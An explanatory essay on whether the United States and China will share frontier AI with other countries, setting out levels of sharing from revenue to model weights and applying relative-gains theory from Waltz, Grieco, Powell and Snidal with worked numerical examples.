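# Will leading powers share frontier AI with other countries?

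## What is frontier AI, who has it, and what could be shared?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build them, and the two governments increasingly decide who abroad may use them. Most other countries depend on what those companies sell and what those governments allow. Whether the two states will share these models or give up their lead depends on international politics as much as on technology.

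*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That includes a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers physics questions, but not a chess program. "Frontier" is harder to define, because what counts changes with every release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. It also counts specialised models and robots, though disputes over foreign access mostly concern general-purpose AI.

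A leading power is a state that can restrict other countries' access to frontier AI built by its own companies or agencies. In 2026 the leading powers are the United States and China, which is some months behind. A middle power has substantial wealth and institutions but no frontier AI developer of its own. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea in roughly this group.

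### What goes into a frontier model

A model is a file of numbers. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense, run huge amounts of data through the program, and adjust the numbers repeatedly until the output improves. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Although producing the weights is very expensive, they can be copied in an afternoon.

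Most of the money spent on frontier AI goes on compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Compute also matters after training. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now let models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, with especially large gains in mathematics, software and science. A country that had a model's weights but few chips would therefore run the model more slowly, and probably with weaker results, than its developer does.

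Chips in turn need electricity and cooling water. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how these inputs limit one another. Each takes a different amount of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips can still be held back by a shortage of power stations. The map is a set of hypotheses and isn't fitted to data from real countries, but the point about bottlenecks is hard to dispute.

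Frontier AI also requires data, people and money. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, code and images, then refine it for particular tasks. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to this refinement. According to Segal, China trains almost half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. He also reports more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Because the US government did not fund most of this technology, it does not own it.

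### Why governments treat it as strategic

On 17 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. The company said it approached the performance of a leading American model (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Six days later the American and British governments published a joint test of how well it could attack computers (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One part gave models a known software flaw and measured whether they could turn it into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The governments tested it unusually soon for a foreign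 company's product because a model with this skill helps its user break into other people's networks, or find the holes in their own first.

The military example is more direct. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude and Palantir software, for the opening American strikes on Iran in February 2026. The system helped them select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In an earlier test, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that served in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures are little evidence of whether the targets were the right ones, but a general staff without such a system would need more time or people to do the same work.

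Economic growth is the weakest of the three cases because it rests mostly on expectation. For example, a model that speeds up chip design yields better chips, which train better models, and the country that owns both pulls ahead in several industries at once. Chip design is among the fields in a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which chose areas where it expects frontier models to have the most impact. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 19.3% in late November 2026, though the tasks are extremely hard by design. Segal sets out two views of where this leads. Middle powers hope that spreading AI through their existing economies will matter as much as inventing it. But if models can speed up the development of their own successors, the gap could widen until those countries can never close it. Both are forecasts,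 but a government that fears the second will give up a good deal to avoid it.

### Who leads in December 2026

The two strongest models sold to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both American and both released in November. Their ranking depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability into one score. Anthropic's model leads the index with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI's is second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On the SemiAnalysis test, OpenAI's model leads with 19.3% to Anthropic's 16.4%. Google is the third American developer near the top.

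| Developer | Model | Index score | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | No |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | No |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | No |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Yes, since 4 November |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 43 | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Yes |

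The scores date from late October to mid-November. Google released the newer Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and it took third place on the index, although Kan and colleagues put it slightly below Carbon. Alibaba's score comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the other Chinese scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

The best Chinese model scores 19 points below the best American one, but such gaps depend on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis changed its mix of tests in October, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. On one of the nine tests, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model measured at the time. Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight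 AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap may soon grow, since EconoTimes has reported that American limits on compute could push Z.ai's next model into 2027.

No middle power appears in the table. Segal counts three notable models from Europe in 2024, compared with forty from the United States and fifteen from China. Späth argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of the technology, however much it spends, because one or two suppliers dominate several of the layers. On this view, other states can choose only the form and terms of their dependence.

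### A ladder of sharing

Those terms vary widely, because "sharing AI" can mean anything from providing funding to granting a seat on the board. The table below orders the possibilities by how much the giver hands over. At the second level, hosted access, the recipient uses a model that runs on its owner's computers, and the owner can cut off access at any time.

| What the giver offers | What the recipient gains | Can the giver take it back? | What could leak to a third state |
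|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the revenue | Money, but no AI capability | It can stop future payments | Nothing technical |
| Hosted access | Use of the model, under the owner's rules | Yes, almost at once | The model's answers, which a third party can train on |
| Chips | Compute to run or train models of its own | Not after delivery, though it can withhold repairs and newer chips | The chips themselves, by resale, or time on them, by rental |
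| Model weights | A working copy to run and alter | No, though it can withhold later versions | The entire model |
| Knowledge of how to train a model | The ability to build successors, given enough compute | No | Whatever the people who learned it carry to their next job |
| A vote or veto over development | A say in what the giver builds, and when | Only by breaking or leaving the agreement | The plans and test results that voters must see |

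Customers of a hosted model send requests to a data centre and receive answers without ever holding the weights, so the owner decides who gets answers and to which questions. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which block some requests about cyberattacks and biology, lowered both models' scores. A foreign ministry that rents such a model for network defence therefore gets less than the model's full ability. Either the company or its government can also end the ministry's access. Segal warns that firms could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content rules. Sharing access exposes the owner to distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's outputs to copy part of its ability.

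A developer that shares a model's weights gives up control of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once a model has been released, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Transferring the weights privately to one allied government would be safer than publishing them, but only as safe as that government's computers, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The recipient would also need the chips to run the model.

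The order of the middle rungs is debatable. A very large shipment of chips may well give away more than a copy of last year's model, because the chips can be used to train next year's. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to combat aircraft. A country that borrows another's aircraft carrier can lose access to it overnight, while one that buys foreign jets keeps them but relies on the seller until it can design and build its own. Hosted access is like the borrowed carrier, and weights are like the purchased jets. Only training knowledge, together with compute, gives a country the equivalent of its own aircraft industry. Clancy and Naugle suggest measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a country's compute and frontier models that comes from its own sources. By that measure, a middle power that rents more American AI becomes less sovereign, even though it gains power.

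### Sharing, ceding and who does the giving

Sharing means letting another state use or hold a capability while keeping one's own. Ceding means giving up a lead, or control over one's own capability, to a rival or an international body. The first five rungs are normally sharing, since an American company that sells access or even hands over weights can still run its own model. Giving a foreign state a veto over what that company may train next is ceding, but giving it an advisory vote that the owner can ignore is not. Some cases are less clear, because a state that gives a close rival enough chips or training knowledge may lose its lead without having agreed to. The distinction is still useful because a government might be willing to sell hosted access to fifty countries but never consider letting any of them decide what it builds.

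Saying that "a state shares" frontier AI is imprecise, because companies own the models. The state controls what crosses the border, mainly through export controls, which are laws requiring government permission, called a licence, before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. A company and its government can want different things. Segal recounts that the Pentagon, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, according to a Straits Times report on Kimi K3. In China, Segal sees the Communist Party as firmly in command of long-term strategy, though the interests of firms and the state do not always coincide there either.

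So the phrase covers two different acts. A state may simply permit a company to sell to a foreign customer, or it may give something of its own, such as public money, time on government computers, or the work of its experts. The joint test of Kimi K3, in which two governments pooled their findings about someone else's model, was a small example of the second. Permitting a profitable sale is weak evidence of generosity. Similarly, a company's refusal to share may not reflect government policy. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship closed, unlike those of earlier ones, but a company that wants paying customers could do that without any instruction from Beijing.

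## Why would a state refuse an exchange that benefits both sides?

Suppose the United States lets an allied government use a frontier model. An American company earns money from it, and the ally gets better network defences and faster paperwork. Unlike a shopkeeper, a government offered such an exchange will often ask which side gains more before accepting it.

Political scientists distinguish between absolute gains, which are what a state gains from an exchange, and relative gains, which are how much it gains compared with others. If leading powers cared only about absolute gains, they would share frontier AI whenever they benefited from doing so. The main theoretical reason to expect otherwise comes from realism, a school of thought that explains international politics through states' competition for security and power.

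### Why realists expect states to watch the gap

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and John Mearsheimer wrote a harsher version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Their shared argument has four steps.

No world government stands above states, a condition realists call anarchy. A company can sue a supplier that cheats it, but no court can force a great power to keep an agreement. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) points out that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

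States put survival first because nobody else will reliably protect them. Waltz accepted that they also want profit and tranquility, but thought they could safely pursue these only once their survival was assured.

States cannot be sure of each other's intentions, especially their future ones. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) turned realism into a detailed theory of when states refuse to cooperate. It quotes Waltz's remark that collaboration can fail even if neither side means any harm. A friendly government may lose the next election, and its successor will inherit whatever that government received.

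Finally, states can turn capability into force. Mearsheimer assumes that every great power has some means of attacking others, and ordinary wealth can buy more. This is easy to accept for frontier AI, which can be used in cyberattacks.

Waltz concluded that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than "Will both of us gain?" If a gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

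Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz thought that states need enough to be secure and that more can backfire, because a state that grows too strong frightens others into arming and allying against it. Mearsheimer argued that no state can know how much is enough, so the safest position is to be the strongest. He expected great powers to keep looking for chances to gain at their rivals' expense until they dominate their own region. He thought the oceans made it practically impossible to dominate the whole world. On Waltz's view, a leader in frontier AI might share widely to keep other countries from allying against it. Mearsheimer's view suggests that the leader would widen its lead for as long as it can. Neither gives the leader much reason to help its main rival.

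Both versions are weak because they use anarchy, which is constant, to explain state behaviour, which varies a great deal. Miller (2024) makes this criticism of realists in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Oye lists arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces, all without a world government. To predict which countries will get access to frontier AI, a theory needs a factor that differs from one pair of states to the next.

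### Grieco's formula

Grieco let the strength of the worry vary. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their basic concern is to avoid falling behind, whether or not they also want to get ahead. He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what a deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. Suppose a deal brings the state 4 and its partner 7. If k = 0, the state counts only its own gain and accepts. If k = 0.5, it subtracts half of the gap of 3, values the deal at 2.5, and still accepts. If k = 2, it subtracts 6, values the deal at −2, and refuses, even though the deal would have made it richer. The deal is worth zero to the state at k = 4/3, and the state refuses it at any higher k.

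Whether a state refuses such an exchange depends on k, its sensitivity to the other side's gains. Grieco expected k to be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an ally, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. It also rises when the partner can easily convert the gain into other kinds of power, and when the state's own relative power has been declining. By most of these criteria, American sensitivity to Chinese gains from frontier AI should be close to its maximum. American sensitivity to Canadian gains should be low, although Grieco thought k stays above zero even between allies.

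A high k doesn't always prevent a deal, because the side that gains more can pay the other. Among Grieco's European cases, Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to bring them into the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to win over Norway. Such payments can be small because each unit the partner hands over raises V and lowers W, narrowing the gap by two. At k = 2, a payment of just 0.4 brings the deal above from −2 to zero. Payments work best when the gains are themselves something like money, since a share of the revenue from a rival's new weapon will not much reassure a state that fears the weapon.

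Lieshout (1992) notes in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's verbal rule is stricter than his formula. Under the verbal rule, a state turns down a deal if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. The formula is more believable, since states often sign lopsided agreements.

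Lieshout's second objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco's formula compares the two sides' gains with each other but leaves out what a state could lose if there is no deal. A state may resent that its ally gains far more from an alliance and still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

Lieshout also proposes that k depends on how far apart the two states are in power. A much stronger state can let a weak one gain, because the weak one will still be weak afterwards. As the gap shrinks, even a small gain by the other state starts to seem threatening, especially when neither can predict the other's behaviour. If this is right, a leading power will share readily with countries far behind it and become more restrictive as a follower gets close. Washington might see a chip shipment to China as a threat when China is a few months behind, even if it would have approved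 the same shipment when China was years behind.

### Powell: the gap matters when force is cheap

Grieco's k describes how much a state minds a gap, but it doesn't explain why. Robert Powell tried to derive the concern from states' situation. According to Miller, Powell objected that realists and their critics had simply assumed different preferences. Economists, by contrast, assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or one of a thousand competitors, and they explain differences in behaviour by differences in the market.

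In Powell's 1991 model, two states care only about their own absolute gains. They trade, and then either can attack the other. How the gains from trade are divided affects who would win a war. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Powell's game, shows the reasoning.

Each state expects to earn 10 next year if there is peace. If one attacks, the winner takes all 20, and fighting costs each side something. Evenly matched states each win half the time, so an attack brings 10 minus the cost of war, which is worse than peace. If they sign the deal that gives one side 4 and the other 7, and the extra strength raises the second state's chance of winning to 70%, an attack is worth 14 to that state, minus the cost of war.

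If war costs 6, an attack brings the second state 8, so it prefers peace. The first state gets 4 this year and 10 next year, so it signs. If war costs only 2, an attack brings the second state 12, so it attacks. The first state then gets 4 this year and, on average, another 4 from the war (30% of 20, minus 2). That total of 8 is less than the 10 it would have had without the deal, so it refuses. A realist would expect this refusal, but the first state refuses because the second would use its advantage to attack, not because it cares about the gap for its own sake.

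In a later review, *Anarchy in international relations theory (1994)*, Powell treats Grieco's formula as at best a shorthand for some deeper model of this kind. For example, k might be 2 where war would do a state little damage and near zero where war would be ruinous. Powell objects to Grieco's apparent view that every state's preferences must contain such a term.

War between the United States and China would be extremely destructive, since both have nuclear weapons. If full-scale war were the only way to use an advantage, neither would have much reason to worry about the other's gains. But a state can also use force by breaking into a power company's network, which is much less risky, and frontier models make such attacks easier. AI could conceivably make full-scale war less dangerous for the attacker as well. Leicht (2025), in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, lists preventing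 a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by the victim of an attack, among the possible military uses of AI. A state that could do that would have much less to fear from starting a war, so by Powell's logic its rival would have strong reason to worry about falling behind in AI. By the same logic, states would worry much less if AI mostly speeds up office work.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it leaves out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. A partner that pulls ahead can drive harder bargains over trade, or set technical standards that everyone else has to follow, without threatening to attack.

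### Snidal: the gap matters less when there are many states

Unlike Powell, Duncan Snidal assumes that states do care about relative gains. In his 1991 model, this concern prevents a lot of cooperation when there are only two states, but the effect shrinks rapidly as others join.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a state cares only about how its own gain compares with the average gain of all other states. It can sign a deal in which it gets 4 and its partner gets 7, provided there are other states outside the deal that gain nothing. With one such state, the average gain of the others is 7 divided by 2, or 3.5, which is less than 4.

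- With two states in the world, the average of the others is 7, so the deal is worth −3 and the state refuses.
- With three, the third state gains nothing, the average is 3.5, and the deal is worth 0.5.
- With eleven, the average is 0.7 and the deal is worth 3.3, nearly as much as to a state that doesn't care about relative gains at all.

The partner does pull ahead, but both of them pull ahead of everybody else.

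Staying out becomes risky for the same reason. In the three-state world, suppose the first state refuses and the other two make a deal that gives them 5 each. The first state is now 5 behind the average of the other two. A government preoccupied with relative gains could therefore sign more agreements than one less concerned about them, simply to avoid falling behind.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. The averaging above shows how this can happen, because states fear particular countries rather than the average one. If the partner in the deal is the one country that might attack, the nine bystanders in the world of eleven don't reduce the danger, and the calculation is the same as in the case of two states.

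An exchange of frontier AI between the United States and China looks like Snidal's worst case for cooperation, because there are only two leading powers. Grieco and Snidal would agree that such an exchange is unlikely. An exchange between the United States and South Korea is closer to the case with many states. Both countries would gain relative to countries outside the deal, and if Washington refused, Seoul could look for another supplier.

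### Repeated dealings and institutions

The best-known reply to realism, Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), is older than either model. It accepts that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, but denies that realists' pessimism about cooperation follows. Keohane and others who took this position, usually called neoliberal institutionalists, saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation.

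One explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two states agree not to steal each other's model weights. With Miller's payoffs, each state loses 1 if both keep the agreement and 5 if both break it. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and each lose 5, when they could have lost only 1.

Over three rounds, each state loses 15 if both cheat and 3 if both are honest. But honesty still isn't rational, because nobody can punish cheating in the last round. Both sides therefore cheat in it, which removes the reason to be honest in the round before. If the number of rounds is open-ended and each side will stop cooperating for good after the first betrayal, honesty is rational as long as there is at least a 20% chance of another round each time.

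International institutions are supposed to make such exchanges easier. Keohane and Lisa Martin wrote in 1995 that institutions "provide information, reduce transaction costs, make commitments more credible". An inspection agency, for example, makes it more likely that a state that cheats will face consequences. Miller agrees with this claim but objects that proponents of the wider argument often use institutions to explain cooperation without accounting for the institutions themselves, much as realists use anarchy to explain conflict. Keohane also thought that relative gains hinder cooperation only when states compete for things like status, which one state can have only if another lacks it.

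Grieco replied that his opponents had solved the wrong problem. Even if perfect inspections removed the fear of cheating, a state might still refuse because it expects its partner to keep the agreement and come out stronger. Fearon (1998) adds in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have less reason to cheat when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but each may also hold out for better terms because it will have to live with the result.

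To sustain cooperation, repetition also requires that both players survive. Miller points out that the game changes once one player can destroy the other. The threat to stop cooperating later does not deter a player who can cheat and then destroy the victim. This is also Powell's concern, and it explains why rivals find it hard to bargain over anything that could decide a conflict between them.

Keohane's argument is a good one for less dangerous exchanges, and a leading power that follows it will offer hosted access more readily than model weights. Hosted access is a repeated game, since the owner can end the service if a customer breaks the rules. Handing over weights is much closer to a single round, because withholding the next version is a weaker punishment.

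### An ally, a rival and a leak

So far each deal has affected only the states that signed it. With frontier AI, a rival may get hold of what a leader shares with another state. Leicht mentions that recipients might pass restricted chips on to the rival, or that the rival's spies and hackers might get into less secure data centres abroad. So a leader might refuse to share even with an ally it trusts if it doubts the ally's security.

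One more term is enough to extend Grieco's formula to this case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader gains 4 by giving an ally access worth 7 to the ally. The leader loses 0.2 for each unit by which the ally's gain exceeds its own, so the gap of 3 reduces its payoff by 0.6. It minds a rival's gains much more, and loses 1.5 for each unit the rival obtains. The access leaks to the rival with probability p. If it does, the rival obtains 6 and the leader loses 9.

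U = 4 − 0.6 − 9p = 3.4 − 9p

The leader shares as long as p is below about 0.38. Above that, it refuses its ally useful and profitable access, even though it has no quarrel with the ally. If it gave the rival the same access directly, for the same payment of 4, it would lose 10.5, for a net loss of 6.5.

Realist assumptions therefore lead to selective sharing, not the general refusal that people often associate with realism. Whether a leading state shares depends on who would receive the technology and how likely it is to spread further. The leader could treat two allies with identical diplomatic relations differently because one has better computer security. It could also offer more to the less secure ally, without trusting it more, by helping it guard its data centres.

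Grieco argued that a theory gains support by being right where it was least likely to be, and suggested economic relations among rich, friendly countries as the hard test for realism. For realism's opponents, the hard test would be military dealings between East and West. By that standard, an American refusal to sell advanced AI to China does little to show which theory is better, because nearly every theory predicts it. A refusal to sell to Britain would be strong evidence for realism if the United States feared British gains, but weaker evidence if it feared leaks to China, because the worry would still be about China.

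The calculation also assumes that refusing does the leader no harm, which was Lieshout's objection to Grieco. Suppose the ally, once refused, buys from the rival, which gains 2 from the sale. Refusing now leaves the leader worse off by 3, so it will share if the probability of a leak is below about 0.71. If the rival would develop the same capability within months anyway, a leak speeds it up only by those months, and the 6 should be smaller.

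Miller argues that when states bargain over something worth fighting for, the division itself can't benefit both sides, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. India got less than it claimed, and for Miller any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit. A lead in AI is like a border in this respect, because it disappears if the rival catches up and can't be divided so that both sides have more. But two countries can use the same model at once, which is a good reason to expect states to share access to models much more often than they cede a lead.

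### An advantage that might compound

Most of this theory developed from the study of trade, territory and conventional arms. It fits frontier AI less easily, partly because the same model serves civilian and military purposes. Lieshout recalls that Adam Smith thought a neighbour's wealth dangerous in war but advantageous in trade, and so made an exception to free trade for industries a country needs for its defence. That exception is hard to apply to a product that both drafts contracts and plans air strikes.

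A second difficulty is that the gains may grow over time. In Waltz's example of a two-to-one split, the larger share is a fixed amount that a state can spend on weapons. If AI models speed up the development of their successors, a small lead now could produce a larger one next year. The closest parallel in the older literature is bargaining over territory. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that bargain repeatedly over land, where the land each holds determines its military odds in the next round. A state that concedes land loses more than the land itself, because it also bargains from a weaker position in every later round. The concession can also create a commitment problem, because the side that grows stronger may later have both the power and the motive to break the deal.

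In the example with the leak, compounding increases the rival's gain while the leader still earns 4 from its ally, so the leader's tolerance for risk drops quickly.

| What the rival gains from a leak | Highest leak probability at which the leader still shares |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any |
| 6 | 38% |
| 12 | 19% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 100 | 2% |

Whether AI advantages compound like this is an open question. Clancy and Naugle expect S-shaped growth, in which a country's AI capability rises quickly at first, then levels off as it runs short of electricity, water and skilled workers. Drawing on foreign resources can postpone the levelling-off but not prevent it. If they are right, a follower could catch up while the leader is stuck, and a leak would set the leader back but not be catastrophic. They also warn that governments may start an arms race once they base their decisions on how their AI power compares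 with an adversary's. Each side would then have a reason to attack the other's supplies of power, water and chips. The belief that the lead is decisive could therefore cause much of the harm by itself, whether or not it is true.

Leaders have to decide whether to share frontier AI without knowing three things that Leicht identifies: whether AI will be mainly a military or an economic asset, how far the best models will stay ahead of those available to everyone, and whether advanced chips will remain scarce. If the main benefits are economic, a lead is useful only once the technology has spread through an economy, and preferably through allies' economies too, so a government that restricts access to its models wastes much of their value. If the main benefits are military and the gap is wide, restricting access makes more sense. In July 2025, Leicht saw trends pointing both ways on the gap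 and on chips.

A government can think that the dramatic forecasts are probably wrong and still restrict exports because of them. Suppose the leader is 90% sure that a leak would give the rival only 6, but sees a 10% chance that it would give the rival 100. The rival's expected gain from a leak is then 15.4, and the highest acceptable leak probability falls from 38% to about 15%. Uncertainty about the benefits of sharing has the opposite effect, but a customer's payments are usually easier to estimate than the consequences of losing a technological race.

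Compounding could make a leader more wary of its allies. The weight of 0.2 on the ally's extra gain assumes that the ally will stay a customer. If access might let the ally build its own frontier models, the leader has reason to increase that weight, and once it passes 4/3, the leader will refuse even if a leak is impossible. A leader with this worry can still rent its models to the ally, as long as it doesn't share how to train them.

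## What can a leading power gain by giving others access?

Renting AI models to other countries brings a leading power benefits besides money. Some of these matter more to a government than the money, and several would disappear if it handed over the models instead.

### Revenue and market share

Developers pay to train a model once, however many people then use it, so sales abroad can help cover that cost. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) puts the compute for training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. It also cites a forecast that the compute for one training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. As an invented example, suppose a model costs 10 to train and, after running costs, brings in 9 from customers at home and 6 from customers abroad. The company would lose 1 if it sold only at home, but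 selling abroad as well would leave it 5 to spend on its next model.

The sum leaves out the trade-off when chips are scarce, because those used to serve foreign customers can't be used to train the next model. The revenue also goes to companies first, and the state benefits through taxes and jobs. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, emphasises the jobs. Companies that want revenue will look for customers who can pay, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

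Governments also worry that a customer they turn away will buy from a rival. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals", as PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reports. This was a change from the Biden administration, which had proposed worldwide limits on access to compute. Allies reacted badly to that proposal, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

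Under the new policy, American companies are to sell "full-stack" packages. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), these combine hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and farming. A country that buys them all from one supplier will find it expensive to switch. But the packages must still comply with export controls, so the United States can pursue market share only within limits set by security officials.

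Competing with a rival for customers is a weak reason to sell the best model, because the seller only has to beat the rival's offer. With their current lead, American companies could win on quality with a model well short of their best. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes Washington for treating the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply entirely. Customers in such a market get a product but have no say in what the company builds next.

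### Stronger allies

Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing AI for cyber defence protects the leader as well as the ally, because an attacker who breaks into an ally's network can read whatever the leader has sent there and may find a way into the leader's own systems. They make a similar argument for sharing AI that detects disease outbreaks early. Even rivals sometimes share for this reason. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because everyone loses from a collision.

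Cyber defence is harder to share than satellite positions, because a model that helps with defence also helps with attacks. An American agency could keep the model and share only its findings, by running it on an ally's software and sending back a list of flaws. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a similar arrangement in intelligence, where European governments relied heavily on surveillance data that the United States collected and chose to pass on. The data made those governments safer but did not bring them closer to being able to collect it themselves.

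A leader that gives foreign laboratories access to its models can also learn from their findings, provided they publish them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that countries that keep AI-driven research to themselves will repeat each other's work, including expensive experiments that have already failed elsewhere. The same paper says that states may treat discoveries as strategic assets rather than share them, so this gain is far from assured.

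### Standards and conditions

A government can attach conditions to access. Trump's executive order on AI exports, printed in the Federal Register (2025), aims to spread American standards and "governance models" worldwide along with the technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest a more cooperative version, in which countries get access to AI in return for following common safety rules. The United States also needs help with its chip controls, which it has had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and access to AI is one thing it can offer such partners.

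AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes great powers giving middle powers exclusive access deals in exchange for natural resources or manufacturing capacity. The great power wants an alliance that shuts out its adversary more than it wants revenue.

All these conditions are easier to enforce on a country that rents a model than on one that already holds the weights.

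### Paying others not to race

A country that expects to share in the benefits of frontier AI has less reason to rush to build its own. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading powers could promise other states money or useful technology to keep them out of a dangerous race. Dennis and colleagues also cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that some kinds of sharing would have the opposite effect.

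Sharing technology can draw a follower into a race it would otherwise stay out of. Suppose the first country to build a very advanced model wins a prize of 100, and trying costs 15. A follower with a 10% chance of winning expects to win 10, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If the leader shares enough technology to raise that chance to 25%, the follower expects to win 25, for a net gain of 10, so it joins. Money doesn't have this drawback. A follower that already has a 25% chance would stay out in return for any payment above 10.

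The follower would have to trust the leader to keep paying after winning. This is a commitment problem, because by then the follower can no longer threaten to compete and the leader has little reason to pay. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

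Rivals might also sabotage a project that frightens them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, predicts that US adversaries will fear that Washington would use advanced AI against their security, sovereignty or regimes. Cheap access to a chatbot would not ease that fear, because a rival would want to know what the leader is training and preferably have some way to stop the training.

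### The leverage in hosted access

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence explains why a government might want others to depend on its companies' computers. In their account, a new bank joins the messaging system that most banks already use because it needs to reach them. As other newcomers do the same, most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, though no one planned it. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, often in the United States, and the government there later finds that it can use them for other purposes.

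A leading power that gives others access can watch what they do, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every cell. It can also cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings. On that definition, a state can benefit from its position without cutting anyone off, as long as others know that it could.

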